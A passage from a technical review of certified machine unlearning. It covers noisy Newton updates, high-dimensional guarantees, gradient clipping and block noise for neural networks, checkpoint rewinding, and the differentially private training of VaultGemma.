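A larger λ makes c smaller, so each example's influence on the model fades faster. Training itself needs no noise, so the model loses no accuracy if nobody requests a deletion. In this form the certificate covers any smooth convex loss, and the developer stores only n numbers in addition to the data.

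Training with noise, for example to protect people whose data is not deleted, makes the gradients random, so the totals are no longer exact. Capping every gradient would give a valid bound, but it would be the same for every example, and the aim is a separate bound for each. For ridge regression, the weights at each step follow a Gaussian distribution, so Benarroch and colleagues can bound each example's gradients with high probability. This is the only case in which they have a full certificate with noisy training.

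They tested that version on predicting depth in photographs of rooms, with T = 800 and K = 80, so a deletion took a tenth as much computation as retraining. The table gives the typical error in metres after one deletion at ε = 0.1.

| Method | Error (m) |
| --- | --- |
| Noise set for each example, most examples | 0.8 to 3.0 |
| Private training, no update | 3.7 to 3.9 |
| Same accounting, one noise level for all | 4.5 |
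| Earlier method with one noise level for all | 5.4 |

An error of four metres makes a depth estimate useless indoors, so at this ε only deleting the easier examples leaves a usable model. The difference between the first and third rows comes entirely from adjusting the noise to the example. The private model did better than adding uniform noise at deletion, although it needs no update. For ε of 0.5 or more, the two uniform methods performed alike.

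The guarantee is narrower than the one Heinzler and colleagues use. The noise level depends on the deleted example, which Heinzler and colleagues rule out because a retrained model could not reproduce that level. Benarroch and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the result with a retrained model that receives the same noise. The guarantee therefore does not cover the noise level itself, and a high level suggests that the deleted example was unusual. They calculate the privacy loss from this disclosure separately. The certificate covers a single request or a group deleted together, but not a sequence of requests.

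Benarroch and colleagues cannot yet bound how much one example's effect can grow during training when the loss is not convex. Their running total of that effect depends on each step shrinking the gap between the training runs with and without the example, or at least not widening it, as happens in a convex problem.

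## Models with as many parameters as training examples

The guarantees for linear models work best when there are far more examples than weights. But a classifier on features from a neural network can have several thousand weights, and its developer may have only a few thousand labelled examples. Two papers from 2025 study deletion when the number of examples n and the number of weights d grow together at a fixed ratio. They differ on how many Newton updates a deletion needs.

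### Why the earlier bounds fail

Suppose each example's features have length about 1 and point in a random direction. Under the logistic loss, each example adds at most 1/4 to the total curvature, so for a model with d weights, n examples add an average of at most n/(4d) per direction. This average can reach 25 with a hundred examples per weight. With one example per weight, it is at most 0.25, and even the direction with the most curvature gets only about 1.

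The penalty supplies a curvature of nλ in every direction. If n = d = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, that is 100, so the penalty swamps the data and holds the weights near zero. To keep the two in balance, the developer has to hold nλ near 1, which means that λ falls as 1/n. The earlier bounds have powers of λ in the denominator, and they behave badly at λ = 1/n:

- The sensitivity bound 2/(nλ) stays at 2, however much data the developer collects.
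- The worst-case residual that Guo and colleagues derive for a Newton update becomes about n, against at most about 2 if the developer makes no update.
- The accuracy bound of Sekhari and colleagues grows as n^1.5, as Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*.

The last bound also makes the wrong comparison here, between the updated model and the best possible one. With one example per weight, even a retrained model falls well short of the best. Both 2025 papers instead compare the losses of the updated and retrained models on a new example.

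The 2024 result that removed d from the deletion capacity has the same weakness. It assumes that each example's loss, including its share of the penalty, has a fixed minimum curvature in every direction. Pandey and colleagues point out that ridge regression violates this assumption when n and d are comparable, because that minimum is proportional to λ and so falls as 1/n.

Each example has more influence on a model with as many parameters as training examples, and this is a real source of difficulty. In ridge regression with n = d, random features and nλ = 1, raising the target value of an average training example by 1 raises the model's prediction for that example by 0.38. With a hundred examples per weight, the rise would be at most 0.01. The length of the noise vector also grows in proportion to √d.

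### The error after one and two updates

Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, start from the trained weights, take one or two Newton steps on the retain set and add fresh noise to the result. They assume that

- the loss is smooth and convex, and neither it nor its derivatives grow faster than a power of the score;
- the regulariser is smooth, strongly convex and a sum of separate terms for each weight;
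- the features are Gaussian, with no direction in which they vary much more than 1/d.

The first assumption allows the squared loss. In exchange, the guarantee can fail for a small share φ of possible datasets.

In their simulations of logistic regression with an L2 penalty and n = d, the distance to the retrained weights fell as d^−0.5 after one update and as d^−1.5 after two. A rough calculation gives the same rates:

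1. The Newton step has at most a roughly constant length, because the deleted gradient has length at most about 1 and nλ is about 1.
2. A retained example's features point in a nearly random direction relative to the step, so the step changes its score by only about 1/√d.
3. Each retained example adds an error proportional to the square of its score change, which is about 1/d. There are about d such errors in nearly perpendicular directions, so their combined length is √d · 1/d = d^−0.5.
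4. A second update starts from a distance of d^−0.5, so scores change by about 1/d. The errors are then about 1/d² each, and their combined length is d^−1.5.

With 2,500 weights, and ignoring constants, the first update leaves a distance of 0.02 and the second leaves 0.000008. Even the data-dependent bound of Guo and colleagues does not capture this, because it replaces one of the two score changes in each squared term with the full length of the step, and so stays about the same size as d grows.

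### The noise needed under a strict guarantee

Zou and colleagues require certified removal with δ = 0 for any set of at most m deleted examples. If the updated weights lie within distance r of the retrained weights, adding noise from the type of distribution that Chaudhuri and colleagues used in 2011 meets this condition, and the noise vector has an average length of dr/ε.

A new example's features point in a random direction, so the noise shifts its score by about 1/√d of the noise's length, or r√d/ε. After one update, r is about d^−0.5 and the shift is about 1/ε whatever the model's size, so adding data and weights does not make the deletion more accurate. After two updates, the shift is about 1/(dε), which approaches zero as the model grows. Zou and colleagues conclude that deleting even one example takes at least two Newton updates.

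The second update takes more computation than the first because it needs the gradient and curvature at a new point, which requires a pass over the whole retain set. The first uses the deleted examples and a stored curvature matrix. In the journal version, *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime* (2025), Zou and colleagues report that full retraining took between 4 and 20 Newton iterations, so stopping after one or two saves roughly 50% to 90% of the computation. They also find that more than two updates are necessary if the number of deletions grows with n.

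### The guarantee as a statistical test

Pandey and colleagues change the definition of the guarantee. Their observer sees one set of weights and has to decide whether it came from retraining or from updating. The observer can make two mistakes: a false alarm, which means calling a retrained model updated, and a miss, which means calling an updated model retrained. A deletion method is ε-Gaussian certifiable if this test is at least as hard as telling a draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 from a draw with mean ε, both with standard deviation 1. At a false alarm rate of α, the miss rate must be at least

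Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − ε)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. Like Zou and colleagues, they allow the condition to fail for a share φ of datasets.

Suppose a Newton update ends 0.03 away from the retrained weights, and the developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.04 to each weight. Only the direction joining the two solutions helps an observer tell them apart, because the noisy weights have the same distribution in both cases along every perpendicular direction. Along that line the solutions are 0.03/0.04 = 0.75 standard deviations apart, so ε = 0.75 regardless of the number of weights. An observer who accepts 5% false alarms flags a model as updated when its value is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the retrained centre. An updated model exceeds that threshold 19% of the time, so the observer misses 81% of updated models.

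| ε | Updated models caught at 5% false alarms | Correct guesses from even odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 6% | 52% |
| 0.31 | 9% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 19% | 65% |
| 3 | 91% | 93% |

An ε in this definition does not mean the same as an ε with δ = 0. At ε = 0.75 and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the Gaussian definition allows an observer to catch almost 1% of updated models, nearly ten times the false alarm rate. With δ = 0, the observer can catch at most 2.1 times the false alarm rate. The Gaussian definition converts exactly into a family of (ε, δ) pairs, and one pair for Gaussian ε = 0.75 is ε = 1 with δ = 0.05. Guo and colleagues used ε = 1 with δ = 0.0001, which corresponds to a Gaussian ε of about 0.31 and requires 2.4 times as much noise as a Gaussian ε of 0.75.

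### One update with Gaussian noise

With Gaussian noise, the standard deviation on each weight is r/ε, so the noise vector is about r√d/ε long instead of dr/ε. The table shows how each quantity scales with d at fixed ε. It labels Zou and colleagues' noise Laplace, as their paper does.

| | One update, Laplace | Two updates, Laplace | One update, Gaussian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to hide, r | d^−0.5 | d^−1.5 | d^−0.5 |
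| Length of the noise vector | d^0.5 | d^−0.5 | constant |
| Shift in a new example's score | constant | d^−1 | d^−0.5 |

One update is therefore enough under the Gaussian definition. Pandey and colleagues prove this for features whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and for up to about n^(1/4) deletions at once. With 10,000 examples that is about 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. Sekhari and colleagues' formula, n/d^(1/4), would give 1,000 at d = 10,000, but they treat λ as fixed.

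They tested the result on logistic regression with an L2 penalty, using ε = 0.75 and n = d at six sizes from 500 to 5,000. For each size they measured how much the updated model's loss on new examples differed from the retrained model's, then fitted a power of d to the averages.

| Examples deleted | Exponent with Laplace noise | Exponent with Gaussian noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03 | −0.47 |
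| 5 | −0.03 | −0.54 |
| 10 | −0.01 | −0.51 |

Both columns match the theory. Increasing the number of weights from 500 to 5,000 cut the error with Gaussian noise to about a third and left the error with Laplace noise unchanged. Gaussian noise also did better than Laplace noise at every ε they tried with 1,255 weights, and the results were similar with twice as many weights as examples. The error grew with the number of deletions m roughly as m^1.4, more slowly than the m² in their bound. They checked every single deletion but drew 1,000 random subsets for larger sets, so the results for five and ten examples may miss the hardest combinations.

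The two kinds of noise satisfy different privacy definitions at the same ε, which accounts for part of the gap between their errors. It does not explain why the errors grow as different powers of d, since changing ε by a fixed factor cannot change how the error scales with d.

### Where the two papers disagree

Three of the October paper's five authors also wrote the May paper, and the two papers agree on the accuracy of a Newton update. Pandey and colleagues take the distance after one update from a theorem in the May paper, and the assumptions on the loss and the regulariser are nearly the same. The papers disagree only about how much noise is needed to hide that distance, because they define the guarantee differently.

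Setting δ = 0 limits the probability ratio at every output, including extremely unlikely ones. The ratio is largest when the noise vector points exactly along the line between the two solutions. In high dimensions a random vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to that line, so the observer hardly ever sees such an output. With 1,255 weights, Laplace noise set for ε = 0.75 gives the observer about as much information as a Gaussian ε of 0.02, enough to guess correctly 50.4% of the time. Most of the noise therefore protects against outputs that almost never occur.

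Pandey and colleagues attribute the extra update to the older notion of certifiability and propose their own to avoid it. Using ordinary (ε, δ)-certified removal would be a smaller change and would also work. With δ = 0.0001, Gaussian noise then needs a standard deviation of about 4.3r/ε. This is about 4.3 times what the Gaussian definition requires for the same numerical ε, but the factor does not depend on d, so one update is still enough for a large model unless the developer wants to guarantee δ = 0.

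Both guarantees cover every choice of which examples to delete, but they depend on the examples behaving like random draws from an assumed distribution. The altered digits in the slow-down attack do not come from that distribution, and raw image pixels also fit the assumptions poorly. For logistic regression with n = d = 1,255, the formula of Pandey and colleagues gives a φ of about four in a billion.

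### What the penalty does

Without a strongly convex regulariser, some directions would have almost no curvature when n and d are equal, and none at all when d is larger. Both papers therefore require one, which rules out the plain L1 penalty. With an L2 penalty, the distance that the noise of Pandey and colleagues has to hide is

r = C₁ √(C₂ m³ / (2 · nλ · n))

where C₁ and C₂ grow no faster than powers of log n. Quadrupling the penalty halves the noise. The theorem treats nλ as a constant, so C₁ and C₂ may hide further powers of it, and the true effect of a stronger penalty could be larger.

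Neither paper tests how accuracy changes with the penalty. Both add λ||w||² to the sum of the losses instead of the average. On that scale, Zou and colleagues fixed λ at 0.1, while Pandey and colleagues used 0.5 for n = d (equivalent to nλ = 1) and 0.2 for n = d/2.

For ridge regression, the retrained model's accuracy has an exact formula. The table assumes n = d, both large, with random Gaussian features, and true weights and label noise of variance 1. The error is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the true value on new examples, and a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. The last column shows how the formula above scales the noise for losses that need deletion noise. Ridge regression does not need it.

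| nλ | Error after retraining | Deletion noise, relative to nλ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.32 |

Setting nλ = 1 gives the best accuracy at any dataset size. Raising nλ to 4 halves the noise but increases the error by about a fifth. With Gaussian noise, the deletion error shrinks as the model grows, so a stronger penalty gains the developer little when the model is large. With one update and δ = 0, the noise never shrinks, so a stronger penalty may be worth the loss of accuracy.

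## Neural networks: clipping, weight decay and noisy fine-tuning

The guarantees for linear models depend on the L2 penalty giving the training objective a single lowest point. A neural network multiplies weights from different layers together, so its objective is not convex, and a penalty of ordinary strength no longer has that effect. The smallest possible example has one weight in each of two layers, predicts y as uvx, and trains on the single example x = 1, y = 1 with the objective

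½(uv − 1)² + (λ/2)(u² + v²)

At λ = 0.1 this has two equally good solutions, u = v = 0.95 and u = v = −0.95, which lie 2.7 apart. A small change in the data can make training end at one instead of the other, so the penalty no longer limits how far deleting an example can move the weights. The solution is unique only when λ is at least 1, but then both weights are zero, so the network has learned nothing.

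Newton updates are also hard to apply to neural networks because training usually stops well short of a minimum, the curvature can be negative in some directions, and the matrix H would have more than 10^14 entries for an image network with 11 million weights.

Many deletion methods for neural networks therefore have no certificate. Zhang and colleagues tested some of them by slightly perturbing the weights of the updated models and measuring how much of the deleted knowledge came back. Models updated with influence functions or gradient ascent behaved very differently from a retrained model, and only plain fine-tuning on the retain set came close to matching it.

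### Clipping in place of convexity

Gradient clipping supplies the missing limit. If the developer shortens every gradient to a maximum length, no step can move the model further than that, whatever the shape of the loss. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, build a certificate on this idea that works for any loss and any original training method. After a deletion request, the developer

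1. shortens the weight vector to length C₀ if it is longer;
2. computes a gradient g on a random batch from the retain set and shortens it to length C₁ if it is longer;
3. moves the weights by −γ(g + λw), where γ is the learning rate, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until they have taken T noisy steps, then fine-tunes on the retain set without clipping or noise.

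The term λw is the gradient of the L2 penalty. Deep-learning practitioners call it weight decay because it shrinks every weight by the same proportion at each step. The ordinary fine-tuning at the end cannot weaken the guarantee because it does not use the deleted data.

The proof compares two runs of this procedure, one from the old model and one from a model retrained without the deleted examples. After the first step both weight vectors have length at most C₀, so they are at most 2C₀ apart. Each noisy step multiplies the gap by 1 − γλ and adds at most 2γC₁, because the two clipped gradients could point in opposite directions. After T steps the noise has to hide a gap of at most

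2C₀(1 − γλ)^T + (2C₁/λ)(1 − (1 − γλ)^T)

The last part resembles the sensitivity bound for linear models, with the clipping threshold C₁ in place of the limit on the loss gradient and weight decay in place of strong convexity.

The table gives values of this bound for one of the settings Koloskova and colleagues used, with C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10 and γ = 0.01.

| Noisy steps | Largest gap without weight decay | Largest gap with λ = 50 |
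| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40.2 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 41.0 | 1.6 |
| 11 | 42.2 | 0.42 |

Without weight decay, the gap never shrinks. With λ = 50, each step halves the starting point's remaining influence, and after 11 steps nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the clipped gradients.

### The noise conditions

The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-certified removal, compared with a retrained model that goes through the same steps, if

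- without weight decay, σ² = (9 ln(1/δ) / (ε²T)) · (C₀ + C₁γT)²;
- with weight decay and γλ between ½ and 1, σ² = (72γλ ln(1/δ) / ε²) · (C₀(1 − γλ)^T + C₁/λ)².

A longer formula covers weaker weight decay.

Suppose there is no weight decay, and C₀ = C₁ = 1, γ = 0.001, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. A single step needs σ of about 10. The best number of steps is C₀/(γC₁) = 1,000, which lowers σ to 0.64. But the noise from 1,000 steps adds up to a standard deviation of about 20 on each weight, twice as much as with one step. Spreading the noise out helps only if the gradient steps in between correct for its effect, and clipping limits their combined movement to a length of 1.

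Weight decay reduces the total noise because it also shrinks the noise from earlier steps. With the best T, the variance per step is proportional to γC₁²/λ, so doubling λ halves it. The starting length C₀ affects only the number of steps, and only logarithmically.

But weight decay shrinks everything the old model learned, including what it learned from the retain set. At λ = 50 and γ = 0.01, 11 steps divide the old weights by 2,048. Koloskova and colleagues originally trained the same network with a weight decay of 0.0005, which is 100,000 times weaker.

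They also propose a variant that clips the weights instead of the gradient to a length C₂ at every step. Any two models are then at most 2C₂ apart before the noise is added, and each step multiplies δ by a fixed factor below 1. This variant needs only about ln(1/δ) steps, but usually more noise per step.

### Accuracy and computing time

Koloskova and colleagues tested both variants on a network with about 4,000 weights for MNIST and one with about 20,000 for CIFAR-10. They deleted a random 10% of the training data at a stated ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The table gives the number of passes over the data needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10. Output perturbation here means clipping the old weights, adding all the noise at once and then fine-tuning.

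| Target accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation | Gradient clipping | Weight clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The savings shrink as the target rises, and 50% is a low accuracy for CIFAR-10. In a harder test, they kept a ResNet-18 image network trained on public photographs fixed and deleted examples only from a small three-layer network on top. Guo and colleagues used a similar set-up, with a linear layer that supports data deletion on top of public features. Gradient clipping reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, after 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. A top network trained with DP-SGD never exceeded 20%, even with only 0.5% of the data to delete and a much weaker target of ε = 50, because group privacy had to cover hundreds of examples.

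The noise levels listed for gradient clipping give a weaker guarantee than ε = 1. In one MNIST setting, the developer takes a single step with C₀ = 0.01 and γC₁ = 0.01, so the two models can be 0.04 apart. Hiding that gap at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 requires Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.15, but the listed value is 0.028, which gives an ε between 6 and 7. The other settings have the same problem, because the listed σ grows as 1/√ε instead of 1/ε. The output perturbation baseline used the full noise for ε = 1, so the comparison favours gradient clipping.

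The old model also probably contributes nothing to the saving over retraining. In the CIFAR-10 setting with 11 halving steps, the remainder of the old weights has length at most 0.01, the clipped gradients add at most 0.2, and the accumulated noise has length about 42, so fine-tuning starts from a practically random network. Koloskova and colleagues report that accuracy drops almost to zero during the noisy steps and then recovers within about one pass over the data. They attribute this recovery to information left over from the earlier training, but its speed more likely comes from the scale of the random weights or from the learning rate, which was 0.06 for fine-tuning and 0.1 in the original training.

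### Why the accuracy collapses

Noise harms larger networks more, because the noise vector gets longer as the number of weights grows. With 4.4 million weights, its length is about 2,100σ. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied the gradient-clipping method to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. They also prove that, within this style of proof, σ has a minimum that holds for any number of steps. When weight decay is weak, the minimum σ² is proportional to γC₀C₁.

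There is a more general reason why the method cannot do much better than retraining. The certificate holds for any two starting models of length at most C₀, and one of them could be a network with random weights. Suppose that starting from the trained model misses a target accuracy 1% of the time after T steps. At ε = 1, starting from random weights can then miss it at most about 2.7% of the time, so retraining from scratch could reach the target in the same T steps. The argument gives no useful bound at large ε, and it assumes that slightly weakening the accuracy target does not make retraining much faster.

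### Noise in blocks

Dolgova and Stich change the method in two ways. They replace the worst-case gap 2C₀ with an estimate, Δ, of how far apart the original and retrained models really are. They also stop adding noise to every weight at once:

1. Split the space of weights into k perpendicular blocks, chosen at random within each layer.
2. Take T noisy, clipped steps in the first block while the rest of the network stays frozen.
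3. Do the same for each of the other blocks in turn, giving each one an equal share of the privacy budget.
4. Fine-tune the whole network without noise.

The value of σ stays the same, but each step adds noise to only 1/k of the directions, so its noise vector is shorter by a factor of √k. In the experiments, T was 2.

On MNIST, they deleted every training image of the digit 5. With ε = 75, test accuracy was 14.2% without blocks and 88.1% with them, compared with 89.3% for retraining. No model can score much above 90%, because the test set still contains the missing digit. With ε = 90, the figures were 34.8% without blocks and 88.5% with them. The next table shows results for ViT-Tiny after deleting a random 10% of CIFAR-10.

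| ε | Blocks | Lowest accuracy during the noisy steps | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2 | 37.6% | 89.7% |
| 50 | 32 | 34.4% | 89.6% |
| 30 | 2 | 21.8% | 88.5% |
| 30 | 32 | 13.5% | 88.7% |

The temporary drop is still severe, but the network now recovers. The number of blocks hardly matters, even though the noise vector in each step is four times shorter with 32 blocks than with 2. Every direction has received noise by the end, so the shorter vectors can't fully explain the recovery. The network also started from public pretrained weights, as the retrained one did, which probably makes recovery easier.

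The main weakness is the large values of ε. At ε = 30 the condition lets two probabilities differ by a factor of about 10^13, so it rules out practically nothing. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, Dolgova and Stich used ε = 165,000. The block method then took 0.8 minutes and had an average test accuracy of 83.8%, while retraining took 44 minutes and had 85.3%. A membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether an example was in the training data, did no better against the updated model than against the retrained one. That is useful evidence, but it covers only one attack, and methods without any certificate passed the same test with higher accuracy.

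### Misestimating the gap

The estimate Δ comes from ten pairs of training runs. Both runs in a pair use the same random seeds and data order, but one replaces the deleted examples with retained ones. For ViT-Tiny with a random 10% deleted, the estimate was 0.25.

If the developer overestimates Δ, they add more noise than necessary. Final accuracy stayed high when Dolgova and Stich overestimated Δ by up to about 30%, and fell beyond that. If the developer underestimates Δ, they don't have to repeat the deletion but must state a larger ε for it. At δ = 0.00001, ε rises from 30 to about 43 if the true gap is 1.3 times the estimate, and to about 79 if it is twice the estimate.

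Ten pairs of runs are too few to show that the gap exceeds Δ only once in 100,000 cases, as a δ of 0.00001 requires. Random deletions also reveal little about how far an unusual person's records, or an attacker's, could move the model. The certificate therefore depends on this measurement, unlike the 2025 method, which uses worst-case clipping.

### Continuing or rewinding

All of these methods start from the finished model. The developer could instead go back to a checkpoint saved earlier in training, when the deleted examples had had less time to affect the weights, and train on the retain set from there. *Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026; first posted in 2025) compares the two approaches. If the original training took T steps, both approaches take K further steps on the retain set, starting from either the finished model at step T or the checkpoint at step T − K. Rewinding therefore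 always takes less computation than retraining. In both cases the developer adds noise only once, at the end.

For strongly convex losses, continuing gives the tighter guarantee. Every step pulls the model towards the one solution of the new objective, and the required noise falls exponentially with K, down to a floor set by the randomness of the batches. For non-convex losses there may be no such solution to move towards, and Mu and Klabjan have a guarantee only for rewinding. If no gradient is longer than G and the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, the average distance to the retrained model after deleting m of n examples is at most

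(2Gm / (nL)) · ((1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K)

where η is the learning rate. For convex losses the bound is 2ηGm(T − K)/n, which grows in proportion to the number of steps the developer saves. The non-convex bound grows exponentially with the length of training.

Mu and Klabjan tested a network with 136,000 weights that predicts long hospital stays from the intake records of intensive-care patients. They deleted about 1% of the data and kept the weights within a ball of radius 10. With their measured G = 0.82 and L = 0.06, and roughly 71,000 training steps, rewinding 14% of the run gives a distance bound of about 19. Any two models in that ball are at most 20 apart, so the theorem barely improves on that limit. It also turns an average distance into a guarantee by dividing by δ, which at δ = 0.00001 would put σ in the millions.

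In their comparison with the method of Koloskova and colleagues, they therefore used ε = 10^7 and δ = 0.2, although their theorem covers only ε up to 1. Each score below is the probability that the model ranks a random long-stay patient above a random short-stay one.

| Model | Score on test data | Score on deleted data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.740 | 0.753 |
| Rewinding 14% | 0.717 | 0.719 |
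| Noisy fine-tuning, same computation | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| Retrained | 0.732 | 0.752 |

The retrained model scores as high on the deleted data as the original did, so the lower score after rewinding takes the model further from the goal of matching the retrained one, though Mu and Klabjan count it in rewinding's favour. Membership inference attacks did no better than guessing on any of the updated models.

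The tests without noise support rewinding more strongly. On the hospital data, rewinding moved the weights towards the retrained model, while continuing training moved them away from both the retrained and the original model. On a face dataset with a ResNet-18, continuing hardly changed the model, probably because training had already reached a point where the gradient was close to zero. Rewinding lowered accuracy on the deleted faces and left accuracy on the rest unchanged, but it did not bring the weights noticeably closer to those of the retrained model.

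Mu and Klabjan also argue that the certificate of Koloskova and colleagues is weaker than theirs. It guarantees that the updated model is hard to distinguish from a retrained model put through the same noisy steps, and that model need not resemble an ordinary retrained one.

### Clipped, noisy gradients throughout training

A developer who clips gradients and adds noise during the original training can satisfy some deletion requests without changing the model. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that DP-SGD clips each example's gradient because nobody has a tight sensitivity bound for general non-convex training. The paper objects that DP-SGD protects against someone who holds the weights, while users of most deployed language models see only the outputs. For those models, the developer may be adding more noise than the threat requires.

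The largest published test on a language model is VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model whose weights anyone can download. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from Google, describes training the model from scratch with DP-SGD on the text used for the Gemma 2 models, about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

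Such a model needs very large batches. Each step used about 518,000 sequences and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.614 times the clipping length C to every entry of the summed gradient. With a billion parameters, the noise vector is about 19,000C long. The sum of 518,000 clipped gradients can be up to 518,000C long, so it can be much longer than the noise. With a batch of 1,000 sequences, the same noise would be at least 19 times as long as the summed gradient. Sinha and colleagues shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens so that they could use larger batches, and trained for 100,000 steps on 2,048 Google TPUs.

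They compare the result with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with the larger version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
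| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training is about five years behind ordinary training. The gap is widest on TriviaQA, which is consistent with the method, because the noise hides facts that appear in only a few sequences. Privacy does not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, which also has a newer design and training recipe.

VaultGemma's privacy benefit showed up in a memorisation test. The test gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model reproduced a detectable share.

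Many developers instead fine-tune an ordinary pretrained model on their private data with DP-SGD. This loses less accuracy, though *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports drops of several points on GLUE, a standard set of language tests, even for methods that train only a small add-on to the weights. Sinha and colleagues warn that such a model may still have memorised personal data from its original training, which the privacy guarantee doesn't cover. Private fine-tuning doesn't make it easier to answer a deletion request about that data.

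### Sequences, documents and people

VaultGemma's guarantee protects one sequence, but a deletion request usually concerns a person. Training packs short documents together into one sequence and splits long ones across several. It can also include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. The table shows the guarantee that group privacy gives someone whose text appears in several sequences.

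| Sequences | ε | δ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10^−10 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 × 10^−10 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 × 10^−7 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.008 |
| 13 | 26 | above 1 |

If a person's data appears in a single sequence, the developer can cite the guarantee of ε = 2 without changing the model. A short post that appears seven times in the training data has ε = 14, and someone mentioned in 13 sequences has no formal guarantee. These are worst-case figures, and the memorisation test suggests that the real leakage is much smaller. To guarantee privacy for each person, the developer would have to group the training text by person and clip each person's combined gradient, which is rarely possible with text collected from the web.

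The certificate for noisy fine-tuning covers whatever set of examples the developer removes, so the unit of protection does not have to be fixed in advance. The developer can remove all of one person's records in a single request at the same ε, provided they can find them all.
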